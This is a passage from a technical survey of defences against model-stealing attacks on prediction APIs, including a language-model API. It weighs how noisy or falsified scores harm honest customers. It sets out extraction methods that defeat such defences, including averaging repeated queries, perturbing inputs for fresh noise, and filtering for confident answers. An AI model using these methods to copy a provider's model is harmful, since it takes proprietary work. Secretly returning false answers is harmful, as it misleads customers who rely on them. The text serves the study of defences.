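Of all the payments with a fraud score of 0.08, for instance, 8% should turn out to be fraudulent. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by their top score, finds the gap between accuracy and average top score in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. The model has an ECE of 0 on the 1,000 photographs above, because its scores match its accuracy, which is 95% on the first group and 60% on the second. If noise lowers every top score to 0.55 without changing any labels, the model is still right on 88% of the photographs, but its ECE rises to 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33.

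If the noise had instead set every top score to 0.88, the ECE would be 0 again, but nobody could use the scores to pick out the 200 doubtful photographs. Users therefore need scores that differ between easy and doubtful cases, as well as a low ECE.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how bad the ECE can get while every label stays the same. The worst case gives each wrong prediction a top score of 1 and each correct one the lowest score that still comes first, about 1/K for K classes. With accuracy a, the ECE is then

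(1 − a) × 1 + a × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − a/K.

The highest possible expected calibration error (ECE) for a ten-class model with 90% accuracy is 0.91. A provider's noise would reach this limit only by chance, because the provider does not know which predictions are wrong. But flattening all ten scores to about 0.1 would give an ECE of 0.80. Obadinma and colleagues study attackers who alter the inputs rather than providers who alter the answers, so their limit shows how much harm is possible, not how much API defences cause.

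Few papers on imitation report calibration. There is more evidence on defences against membership inference, in which an attacker uses the scores to work out whether a record was in the training data. *Diffence* (2023) compares several such defences on three image datasets. One, HAMP, reduced accuracy by only 0.23 percentage points on average but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 222.3%, from 0.139 to about 0.45. *Diffence* suggests that this is because HAMP encourages flatter scores. The ECE of *Diffence*'s own method stayed between 0.126 and 0.142, so a defence need not make calibration much worse. However, *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) argues that there is a trade-off between calibration and defence, because calibration makes scores more informative while many of these defences make them less so.

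ADS-C, the 2026 defence that limits its noise separately for each input, can leave customers with a near tie between the top two classes on about 90% of the images that the model classifies correctly, according to a rough estimate from the published results. Ullah and Khojasteh describe the loss to users as "exactly zero" because no label changes. Their largest reduction in surrogate accuracy on CIFAR-100 came at a noise strength λ of 3. Without the limits, noise of that strength removed 64 of the API's 71 points of accuracy, so it was enough to change the label on about nine in ten of the correctly classified images. ADS-C keeps the noise just below the level that would change each label, leaving a margin of 0.05. The top class then scores only about 5% more than the runner-up, so its score cannot be above 0.52, compared with a median top score of 0.994 before the defence.

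Someone who sends every photograph with a top score below 0.9 to a person would now send nearly all of them. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that applications using all the scores, such as risk calibration, are harmed. They argue that the harm falls almost entirely on the imitator, because an honest customer of a classification API reads only the label. A provider whose customers read only labels could drop the scores without harming them.

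The original scores may not be well calibrated either. The same CIFAR-100 classifier had a median top score of 0.994 but was right on only 71% of test images, which suggests that it gave high scores to many wrong answers. Customers who need probabilities often have to correct the scores using their own records of the correct answers. One standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant. This can greatly increase the distortion measured in defence papers, which is the difference from the model's original scores rather than from the correct answers.

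### Distortion as a measure of harm

Tang and colleagues chose distortion as a general measure because each use of the scores would otherwise need its own measure. Mazeika and colleagues argue that customers benefit from a guarantee that the returned scores are close to the true ones. The value of such a guarantee can be worked out in the fraud example.

With two classes, distortion is twice the change in the fraud score. Suppose the true probability p is above 0.05 but the returned score r is below 0.05, so the shop skips a check it should have made. This mistake costs an extra 100 × (p − 0.05) dollars on average. Because r is below 0.05, this is less than 100 × (p − r) dollars, which is $50 times the distortion. The same limit applies to an unnecessary check, which also never wastes more than $5.

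A distortion limit of 0.1 therefore guarantees that noise costs the shop no more than $5 per payment. That is a weak guarantee compared with the average cost with true scores, which was about $0.22 per payment for the 100 payments above. The reverse sigmoid raised the total cost of those payments from $21.70 to $500, although its average distortion was only 0.12. Hard labels, read as scores of 1 and 0, had an average distortion of 0.01 and led to a total cost of $59.70.

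Equal distortions can also have different effects. Lowering payment C's score from 0.40 to 0.30 is a distortion of 0.2 and costs the shop nothing, because it checks the payment anyway. Lowering a score from 0.14 to 0.04 is also a distortion of 0.2, but it makes the shop skip a check and costs it $9 on average. Neither change would affect the decisions of a shop that only wanted to catch payments more likely to be fraudulent than not.

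A cautious customer could use a published distortion limit ε to allow for the largest possible error. The true fraud probability is at most r + ε/2, so the shop could safely skip a check only when r + ε/2 is no more than 0.05, which is impossible if ε is above 0.1. But noise with ε at or below 0.1 barely affected the surrogates in the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues. For a decision with such a low threshold, a limit small enough to reassure customers therefore hardly protects the model.

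Distorting scores can harm customers while helping the imitator. When Ullah and Khojasteh divided their CIFAR-100 classifier's logits by 4, the median top score fell from 0.994 to 0.42, but the predicted labels did not change. Surrogates trained on these flatter scores were 4.7 points more accurate than those trained on the original scores. The flatter scores helped for the same reason a higher temperature helps in distillation.

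The alternative is to measure the harm by its effect on the user's decision, as the definition in *Model Privacy* allows. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) does this for services that make a prediction and then use it to choose the best plan. It measures the harm from a defence as regret, meaning how much worse the resulting decision is. In the table of three payments, the altered scores had a regret of $18 − $12 = $6.

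The defence proposed there alters the chosen plan instead of the prediction, and only near the point where the best plan switches from one to another. The two plans are almost equally good there, so a user given the wrong one should lose little. The paper proves a limit on this loss, called regret, and reports that the defence can make the tested attacks less accurate, but it leaves attackers who account for the defence to future work.

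Regret is the better measure when a provider knows how customers use the answers. A general-purpose API serves customers with many different thresholds, which the provider usually doesn't know. The provider could at least test how its noise affects a few typical uses, such as making decisions at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.5, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and selecting doubtful cases.

### Missing scores and false scores

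A shop that receives no scores knows that they are missing, so it can check every payment or none, build its own risk model, or choose another provider. These options may be expensive, but the shop can work out the cost before signing a contract. Withholding scores also makes a model harder for outsiders to examine, according to Mazeika and colleagues.

Customers who are not told that scores have been altered will probably treat them as true. Obadinma and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people relied more on a system when it reported high confidence. In one set of user studies, a few confident but wrong answers damaged both trust and performance. Customers may notice wrong labels and blame the provider, but a false score on a correct label is harder to notice.

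Wang and colleagues want Caliber's altered answers to remain plausible, and they propose altering them only for accounts the provider suspects of imitation. A customer flagged by mistake then gets noise instead of a ban, which they see as an advantage, and the provider can flag accounts more readily. But a ban may harm the customer less, because a banned shop can complain or switch to another service the same day, while a shop receiving noise may go on making bad decisions for months.

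Wang and colleagues also point out that moderate noise mostly affects the lower-ranked scores and usually doesn't change the label. This noise is still a problem for the fraud shop, which relies on the lower-ranked score.

Customers can test scores against outcomes. If the API gives a score of 0.00 to payments like B, about eight in every hundred of them will turn out to be fraudulent, and the shop should soon notice. The test takes longer for rare events, and it is difficult for customers who never learn the right answer. It can show that the scores are wrong, but not whether the cause is deliberate noise, a change in the data or a poor model.

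*Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can deliberately train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of inputs while keeping overall accuracy high. A lender, for example, could use this to turn away certain applicants while claiming to be cautious. The paper proposes an audit in which the institution uses a zero-knowledge proof to prove its model's calibration error on a reference dataset without revealing the model. The audit can miss the manipulation if the dataset lacks the affected kind of input, and some versions of the attack are much harder to detect than others.

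An audit like this would suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret and still assure customers that its scores are well calibrated. A provider that adds enough noise to spoil the calibration should fail the audit.

A provider could also disclose that it alters the scores, how large the distortion can be, and whether it can change the order of the classes. The fraud shop could then have raised its threshold to 0.07 or, if the noise was too strong for that, ignored the scores. Disclosure would do little to weaken a defence that already works against imitators who know about it. If a defence works only while customers are unaware of it, the provider is relying on honest users to trust scores it knows are wrong.

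## Noise that can change the predicted label

An imitator can discard the scores and train on the labels alone, so a provider that wants more protection than a label-only API offers has to return some wrong labels. Prediction poisoning does this when it is not constrained to preserve the predicted label. Customers receive wrong labels too, and when the noise is random, most of these labels go to the customers whose inputs are hardest to classify.

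### How often noise reverses two classes

The simplest noise of this kind adds an independent random number to each logit. Suppose each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the top class leads a rival by a gap g. The two classes change places when the rival's random number exceeds the leader's by more than g. The difference between two independent normal numbers is also normal, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so

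P(reversal) = Φ(−g / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. At σ = 1, the chance of a reversal is about 24% for a gap of 1 and 0.2% for a gap of 4.

The fox photograph has gaps of 0.69 to dog and 1.79 to cat. At σ = 1, dog overtakes fox 31% of the time and cat does so 10% of the time. Sometimes both do, so the label changes in about 35% of cases. For any number of classes, the chance that the label survives is

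∫ φ(u) × Πⱼ Φ(gⱼ/σ + u) du.

Here u is the noise on the top class in units of σ, φ is the standard normal density, and the product is the chance that no other class j gets a higher noisy score. As the noise grows, the probability that the label stays the same falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K for K classes, the chance of picking that label at random.

The next table applies the two-class formula at σ = 1 to a well-calibrated model, for which a gap of 1 means the original label is right 73% of the time.

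| Gap | Chance of reversal | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 24% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 8% | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

Noise changes the label most often in near ties, but the original label there was hardly more accurate than a coin toss, so the customer loses little. The largest loss, about 11 points, comes at a gap close to 1, where the original label was doubtful but still useful.

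### Setting the noise from the median margin

Wang and colleagues' August 2026 defence, Caliber, uses this kind of noise. The provider has to choose the noise level, σ, and a value that suits one model may make another too inaccurate to use. For example, lowering ImageNet accuracy to 40% took a σ of 5.00 for ResNet-50 but only 2.83 for the more accurate ConvNeXt-T.

Caliber therefore measures noise relative to S, the median margin over a set of validation inputs:

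v = σ² / S².

At v = 1, σ equals the median margin. For any model, the runner-up then has a 24% chance of overtaking the top class on an input with exactly that margin. The chance is 36% at half the median margin and 8% at twice the median.

The provider runs the model once on the validation inputs and works out how accuracy would fall at different noise levels. It then fits a curve to the results:

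share of above-chance accuracy kept = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p).

Accuracy stays nearly flat under weak noise, drops quickly around v₅₀ and levels off at a small remainder c. The exponent p sets how steep the drop is. Solving the equation for v gives the noise level for any target accuracy. With invented values of c = 0, v₅₀ = 1 and p = 1, a provider that wants to keep 80% of the above-chance accuracy would set v = 0.25, which makes σ half the median margin. A 100-class model with 64% accuracy would fall to 1 + 0.8 × 63, or about 51%.

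Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, measured accuracy differed from the target by an average of 1.1% of the target value, and by 5.0% at most. A provider can skip the fitting and use a curve from other models on the same task, but the average error on CIFAR-100 then rises to 8.8%, and to about 12% for ResNets. At 12% error, a provider aiming for 50% accuracy could give customers only 44%.

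Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on the accuracy, A, that remains after the noise. Write A₀ for the original accuracy, π for the average chance that a correct label survives, and β for the average chance that noise lifts the true class above the class the model wrongly chose. Then

A₀π ≤ A ≤ A₀π + (1 − A₀)β.

The lower bound counts only the correct labels that noise leaves unchanged. The upper bound adds the most that accuracy could gain from noise correcting wrong labels, which depends on β, a value always below one half. For a model with 80% accuracy, π = 0.9 and β = 0.2, accuracy under noise lies between 72% and 76%. At a noise level that keeps 85% of the original accuracy, the bounds were 2 to 3 points apart on CIFAR-10, 6 to 8 on CIFAR-100 and 6 to 14 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Measured accuracy was always within the bounds.

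More labels change than the fall in accuracy suggests, because noise often replaces one wrong label with another. At the setting meant to keep 75% of the original accuracy, 42.6% of labels changed on CIFAR-100 and 39.1% on MMLU. Among the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins, 72.8% changed on CIFAR-100 and 59.8% on MMLU. About a third of labels also changed among the other four fifths, where the margins were larger.

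### Copies of the noisy model

To test whether a surrogate inherits the errors, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. The imitator sent the API each of the other 25,000 images once, without knowing their true labels, and trained three surrogates on the returned scores. The percentages in the first column show how much of its original accuracy the API was meant to keep.

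| Setting | API | ResNet-56 surrogate | ResNet-110 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.0% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 51.5% |

At the 75% setting, the API lost 16.8 points of accuracy and the surrogates lost 8.6 to 10.8, so all three surrogates were more accurate than the answers they had learned from. Noise that pushes one fox photograph towards "dog" may push a similar one towards "cat", and training on both partly cancels the errors. A customer who submits a single photograph gets no such averaging. With enough suitable photographs, that customer would get more accurate labels by training a model on the API's answers than by using the answers directly.

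If a provider used this noise for everyone instead of only for suspected imitators, its customers would end up with worse predictions than the imitator.

The defence did better in the MMLU test. The API served Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and returned scores for the answer letters. The imitator sent 12,042 questions and used the answers to train three smaller models from the same family, which could already answer many of the questions.

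| Setting | API | 0.5B surrogate | 1.5B surrogate | 3B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | – | 44.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| No noise | 72.0% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| 95% | 68.2% | 48.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% |
| 85% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |

At the 75% setting, the two larger surrogates did slightly worse after the attack than before it, while the smallest still gained 2.3 points. But the API's accuracy had fallen to 53.1%, below what the 1.5B model achieved on its own, so a customer would have been better off using that model than the API.

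Milder noise had much less effect. At the 95% setting, the API lost 3.8 points and the 3B surrogate lost none. Given the test size of 2,000 questions, Wang and colleagues treat the fall from no noise to the 75% setting as statistically reliable, but not each smaller step.

### Asking the same question again

Because the noise is independent and has a mean of zero, an imitator can reduce it by sending the same input M times and averaging the returned logits. The standard deviation of the noise then falls from σ to σ/√M. For the fox photograph at σ = 1, averaging 16 answers cuts the chance of a changed label from 35% to under 3%.

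The table shows how well this worked against the 75% setting on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-110 surrogate. The costs are based on Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per query.

| Queries per image | Total queries | Cost | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | $2.50 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | $5 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 100,000 | $10 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 200,000 | $20 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 400,000 | $40 | 60.4% |

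Without any noise, the surrogate reached 60.5% in the same experiment, so averaging 16 queries per image removed nearly all of the protection. Honest customers can also average out fresh noise, but this raises their costs because they have to buy each answer several times to get the quality they paid for.

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of combining repeated answers can beat averaging in the worst case. To reduce the noise on one input from v to a level v_use that the imitator can tolerate, they need at least

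M ≥ v / v_use

queries. Going from v = 1 to 1/16 takes 16. The proof relies on the fact that the average of the M answers contains everything they reveal about the true logits, and its expected squared error per logit is σ²/M.

This bound applies to recovering the logits of a single input, which an imitator doesn't need to do. A surrogate learns from many different images, and in the tests above it recovered about 40% of the accuracy the API had lost, with only one query per image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved a minimum number of queries for copying a whole model under this defence.

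A provider can stop exact repeats from helping by deriving the noise from the input, so that the same photograph always gets the same noise. The surrogate then stayed at 50.3% with 16 queries per image. The imitator can still get new noise by slightly cropping a photograph or rephrasing a question, which barely changes the true logits. Wang and colleagues expect a determined imitator to do this, but they did not measure how well it works.

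Fixed noise also stops honest customers from getting different answers for the same photograph, but if an answer is wrong, asking again won't correct it.

### When the API returns only labels

A provider can add the noise internally and return only the resulting label. Wang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-110 API to about 47% this way. A surrogate trained on these labels with one query per image reached 44.9%, compared with 60.5% when trained on the original model's labels. The surrogate also reached 60.5% with unaltered scores in the repeated-query experiment, so withholding the scores alone would not have reduced its accuracy, and all of the protection came from the wrong labels.

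An imitator can take a majority vote over repeated answers instead of averaging them. This works because the original top class is still the most likely to win under equal, independent noise. With 64 queries per image, the accuracy of the voted labels rose from 47.3% to 63.1%, close to the original model's 64.0%, and the surrogate reached 56.0%.

Voting on noisy labels is much less efficient than averaging noisy scores. Four noisy score lists per image produced a better surrogate (56.9%) than 64 noisy labels did, even though the API was about equally inaccurate in both experiments. A provider that is willing to return wrong labels should therefore withhold the scores too, if it wants imitators to need as many repeated queries as possible. Customers would lose the scores and some correct labels.

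### Randomising answers only near the boundary

The original label is hardest to recover by repeating the query for inputs whose top two scores are close. An imitator who averages scores needs roughly 8σ²/g² queries to reduce the chance of a reversal to about 2%, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and g is the gap between the top two. With σ = 1, that is 8 queries for a gap of 1 and 800 for a gap of 0.1. Attacks that search for the decision boundary need these inputs, so a provider might alter only the answers near the boundary.

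*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a defence for classifiers with two classes. It treats inputs within a distance Δ of the boundary as sensitive. The API finds them by changing one feature at a time, first to Δ above its original value and then to Δ below, and checking whether the label changes. With 113 features, this takes 226 extra predictions per query.

If the input is sensitive, the API keeps the true label with probability

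p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and otherwise returns the opposite label. Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the distortion limit in earlier sections. At ε = 0.01, the true label survives 53.5% of the time, so the answer is close to a coin toss. At ε = 0.64, it survives 78% of the time. The API stores each altered answer and repeats it if the same input comes back.

The formula comes from a requirement on pairs of answers. Suppose two sensitive inputs both get the answer "spam". Their true labels match if the API kept both or reversed both, and differ if it reversed only one. If matching and differing labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they match are

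[p² + (1 − p)²] / [2p(1 − p)].

Setting these odds equal to e^ε and solving gives p. At ε = 0.01 the odds are 1.01 to 1, so the two answers give almost no information about whether the boundary runs between the inputs. Zheng and colleagues call this property boundary differential privacy.

They conclude that an imitator cannot locate the boundary inside the sensitive zone with any number of queries. But the guarantee covers only comparisons between two answers. If the API keeps 53.5% of true labels, about 800 different inputs from one side of the boundary are enough to show which label is more common there. Storing answers does not prevent this, because no input repeats. When the model is linear, fitting a single boundary to all the answers averages out the noise automatically.

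In the experiments, the imitator copied a logistic regression and a small neural network on two datasets, one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of incomes. The defence lowered agreement between copy and original on sensitive inputs by up to 12%, with Δ at 1/8 on features scaled from −1 to 1 and ε at 0.01. The size of the zone mattered more than the strength of the noise, since strengthening the noise by reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered agreement by at most 4%. When the two methods had the same overall effect on the copy, altering only sensitive answers lowered agreement near the boundary by 5 to 7% more than reversing labels at random everywhere.

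The API left more than 80% of answers unaltered in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and a smaller share in the fourth. Zheng and colleagues seem to have measured this on the imitator's own queries, many of which sit close to the boundary, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer changes. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) describes the protection as very significant, but notes that Zheng and colleagues did not discuss how to set ε and that, with many queries, copies in their experiments could still reach nearly 90% agreement with the original model. An imitator might also avoid searching for the boundary. The simple algorithm that beat Chandrasekaran and colleagues' boundary noise learned from a fixed batch of inputs, and Zheng and colleagues tested only an attack that searches for the boundary.

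### Altered decisions in linear optimisation

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (October 2026) applies the same idea to services that predict what each option will cost or earn and return the best plan, such as a set of videos to recommend. Its defence looks for neighbouring plans that would become best if the vector of predicted values were rotated by at most a small angle θ. If it finds any, it returns a plan chosen at random from among them and the best plan.

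Returning a class label is a special case in which each class is a plan and the logits are the predicted values. The fox photograph's logits of (1.79, 1.10, 0) would have to rotate by 13° (0.234 radians) for "dog" to tie with "fox". If θ is at least that large, the service may return "dog".

The regret, measured here by the service's own predictions, satisfies

average regret ≤ L × θ × average length of the predicted values,

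where L is the largest distance between two plans. Written as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), two labels are √2 apart, and the fox photograph's logits have a length of 2.10. At θ = 0.234, the bound for this photograph is √2 × 0.234 × 2.10, or 0.70. Returning "dog" gives up 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69, so the bound is almost exact here. Halving θ halves the bound.

The service remembers one random choice for each set of candidate labels, not for each input. Every photograph that is nearly tied between fox and dog therefore gets the same label, so an imitator gains little from sending slightly cropped versions. However, if the random choice was "dog", the defence has only moved the boundary slightly, so that it labels borderline foxes as dogs. The only customers harmed are those with borderline foxes, who always get the wrong answer. An imitator who copies the moved boundary gets a model that is slightly wrong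 in the same places and as good as the original elsewhere.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the average error of an imitator who treats every returned plan as the best one, and this bound never decreases as θ grows. In simulations with up to 3,000 queries, the tested attacks recovered an undefended prediction model almost perfectly. With θ at 0.0015, their error was higher but kept falling as they sent more queries. On a video recommendation task with real user data, the boundary-seeking attack did better than a plain one when the noise was weakest, but its error grew faster as the noise increased. The paper measured regret using predicted clicks rather than actual ones, so users' actual loss could be larger or smaller.

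### Who receives the wrong labels

An average error rate can hide how unevenly the errors fall. Suppose 90% of an animal classifier's queries come from a zoo with clear photographs, where the top two classes' scores differ by 4, and 10% come from a biologist with blurred night-time pictures, where they differ by 1. At σ = 1, noise would change 2.6% of all labels, but 0.2% of the zoo's and 24% of the biologist's.

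Wang and colleagues' figures for small margins support the general pattern. Who would be hurt is more speculative, because none of these experiments followed real customers. Borderline inputs could come from people with early signs of a disease, loan applicants near the cut-off, or members of groups that were rare in the training data. Customers are also most likely to want a second opinion in these cases.

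The noise can also make an API inconsistent. When each answer has a 24% chance of being reversed, two answers to the same question disagree 36% of the time. If the noise is derived from the input, identical inputs always get the same answer, but two loan applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar could still get opposite answers. The bank would have to explain the difference to them without knowing that the provider's noise had caused it. Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether the bank or the provider would be liable, but they say providers should keep this kind of noise out of safety-critical uses and offer customers a way to appeal.

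An audit would easily reveal fresh noise. If a customer sends one such borderline photograph ten times, the chance that all ten answers agree is about 6%. Fixed noise is harder to find, because the customer needs inputs with known answers. If the noise lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%, the customer needs about 1,000 such inputs to show that the drop is unlikely to be chance. An auditor with a separate account might receive unaltered answers and approve a service that alters the customer's.

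### Trust in the provider

There seems to be no public case of a provider caught selling deliberately wrong class labels, so the damage to its reputation can only be inferred. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations among the company's defences against copying, but does not list deliberately wrong answers.

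The closest documented case involves text from Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, users objected to a restriction on requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic openly redirected users to a weaker model if they asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics. The company estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

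Even so, the reaction was strong. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the hidden approach "shockingly hostile". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes researchers who were also unhappy about paying for a model that did not do what they expected. Engadget wrote that the documentation did not mention the restriction, but Fortune and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) both say it was in the system card, Anthropic's document describing the model, so disclosure there evidently did not satisfy users.

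Anthropic apologised within days. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. Critics objected to the restrictions as well as the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, and others objected to a leading laboratory restricting its rivals' research. The case therefore shows that hidden degradation can provoke a backlash even when it affects few requests, but it does not show how customers would react to noise in a classifier's labels.

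Customers may suspect deliberate degradation even when there is none. In April 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that some of Claude's heaviest users were complaining of a decline in its performance. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three product changes that had not affected the API, and said it never intentionally degrades its models. A provider that adds noise to its labels could not honestly say the same, and its customers would have reason to suspect the defence whenever an ordinary fault made the answers worse.

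## Altering answers only for suspicious queries or accounts

Noise strong enough to hinder an informed imitator also ruins the service for customers. Several defences therefore estimate how suspicious a query or account is, and alter the answer only if the estimate is high. Wang and colleagues recommend using Caliber's noise this way. With a perfect detector, honest customers would lose nothing, and the provider could send imitators nonsense. Most real detectors rely on the assumption that an imitator lacks suitable data and has to send unfamiliar inputs.

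### Adaptive misinformation

In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi compared the top scores that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave to different images. Test images mostly got scores close to 1. Images from two attacks, one using CIFAR-100 photographs and the other using artificially altered pictures, tended to get lower scores. Their defence uses this difference to decide which answers to alter.

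A detector treats an input as familiar if the model's top score is above a threshold τ. Raising τ flags more queries from imitators, but also more from customers. Classifiers can give high scores to inputs unlike their training data, so the provider also trains the model on unrelated images, using a loss that encourages equal scores for all classes.

A second model supplies the misleading answers. The provider trains it on the original data to avoid the correct class, by minimising

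−ln(1 − score for the correct class).

This loss is zero when the correct class gets no probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted answers unrelated to the true ones because prediction poisoning leaves too much of the original answer in place. On MNIST and Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs, surrogates trained on poisoned scores were still about 50% accurate when the API's own accuracy had fallen to zero.

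The API then blends the two models' scores:

returned scores = (1 − α) × true scores + α × misleading scores

α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000 × (top score − τ)))

When the top score equals the threshold τ, α is one half. A top score 0.005 higher lowers α to 0.007, and one 0.005 lower raises it to 0.993, so almost every answer comes from one model or the other. The fox photograph has a top score of 0.60, so the customer gets the true scores if τ is 0.5, but if τ is 0.7 gets the misleading ones, perhaps (0.02, 0.38, 0.60), which make "cat" the top label.

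A picture of furniture and a blurred photograph of a fox can both produce a low top score. The detector cannot distinguish them, so customers who submit difficult photographs get deliberately wrong answers.

On Flowers-17, the defence held the surrogate to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, when both left the API about 91% accurate. The undefended API was 98.2% accurate, so either defence reduced the accuracy customers received by about seven percentage points.

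An imitator who knows about the defence could keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to be true. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of the imitator's queries would get confident answers, and that the provider could flatten the true scores or sharpen the misleading ones until both looked equally confident. Flattening the true scores would harm every customer who uses them. Tang and colleagues' best recovery attack also undid nearly all the protection on two datasets.

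### Ensembles of models

A provider can also train the models themselves to treat unfamiliar inputs differently. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) describes one such defence, the Ensemble of Diverse Models, in which the provider trains several models to be accurate on familiar inputs and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Three such models would all label a clear photograph of a fox "fox", but they might label an armchair "fox", "dog" and "cat". An imitator who sends photographs of furniture gets answers that follow no consistent rule, which makes them hard to learn from. A customer with unusual animal photographs could also get inconsistent answers.

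In 2025, Cheng and colleagues proposed MISLEADER, a defence that also uses an ensemble but treats every query alike, without measuring how suspicious it is. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is becoming unreliable, because large models train on broad public data and imitators can collect similar data.

To train the defended model, the provider simulates an imitator who sends cropped, flipped, distorted, recoloured and grey versions of the training images. The provider alternately trains the simulated surrogate to match the defended model and changes the defended model to increase the surrogate's error. These changes keep the defended model close to the original on unaltered images. The provider repeats this with three network designs and averages their scores.

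The API's accuracy on ordinary test images rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% for CIFAR-100, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the ensemble. Customers who send grey or cropped photographs might get less accurate answers, because the training treats such images as an imitator's queries.

### An account's recent queries

One odd photograph is weak evidence. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each query together with the account's other recent ones, using the latest 16 or 32 in total. The network reduces every photograph to a list of features, and the provider stores the mean and spread of these features for each class in the training data. It then groups the account's queries by predicted class and measures how far each group is from the stored values. For a single feature, the distance is

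(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training foxes. An account's distance from these foxes is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A customer's foxes have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so their distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. An imitator sends furniture, and the items that the model labels "fox" have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so their distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The account's suspicion score averages the distances for each class, weighted by the number of queries in that class, so a customer who sends only foxes is not penalised for the missing dogs and cats. If the score exceeds a threshold, the API returns a random answer.

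The extra evidence lets D-ADD catch far more of the imitator's queries. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of honest CIFAR-10 queries, D-ADD missed 0.03% of the imitator's queries, while a detector using only the top score missed 34%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 4.8% and 60%. PRADA, an older account-level detector, missed 96% on CIFAR-10. It checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution, and an imitator can pass that test by using photographs from a single unrelated collection.

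### How much of a class the queries cover

The defence in *QUEEN* measures how much an account has already learned. It maps each photograph's features to a point on a plane and draws a circle around the centre of each class, with a radius equal to the average distance of the training images from that centre. Each new query inside the circle covers a small area around its point, and a query at the centre counts about 3.4 times as much as one at the edge. The API returns true scores until the covered area reaches a set share of the circle, such as 20%. After that, it falsifies the scores for any query that would cover new area.

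The falsified scores are meant to reverse the surrogate's training step. As the first section explained, the slope of the loss for each logit is q − p, where q is the surrogate's score and p is the API's. If the API returns 2q − p instead of p, the slope becomes

q − (2q − p) = −(q − p).

For the fox photograph and a surrogate that gives every class one third, the API would return (0.07, 0.37, 0.57). The provider cannot see q, so it estimates q by averaging the scores of several models trained on parts of its own data. If the formula gives negative numbers, the provider uses the valid score list that points most nearly in the same direction.

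Queries outside the circle always get altered scores, but the label stays the same. A customer with unusual photographs therefore gets altered scores from the first query. A large customer with varied, ordinary photographs may also eventually cover enough of the circle to look like an imitator.

### A defence for graph networks

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, protect graph neural networks, which classify structures made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Their defence, GraphRP, judges each query alone. It summarises a graph by features such as how many links its nodes have, how tightly they cluster, and the leading eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the whole pattern of links. It then measures the squared distance d from this summary to the nearest of five typical summaries of the training data. The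 strength of the defence is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − τ))).

The API adds a learned disturbance, multiplied by α, inside the network's layers. The threshold τ starts at a value that 5% of honest graphs exceed, and training then adjusts it.

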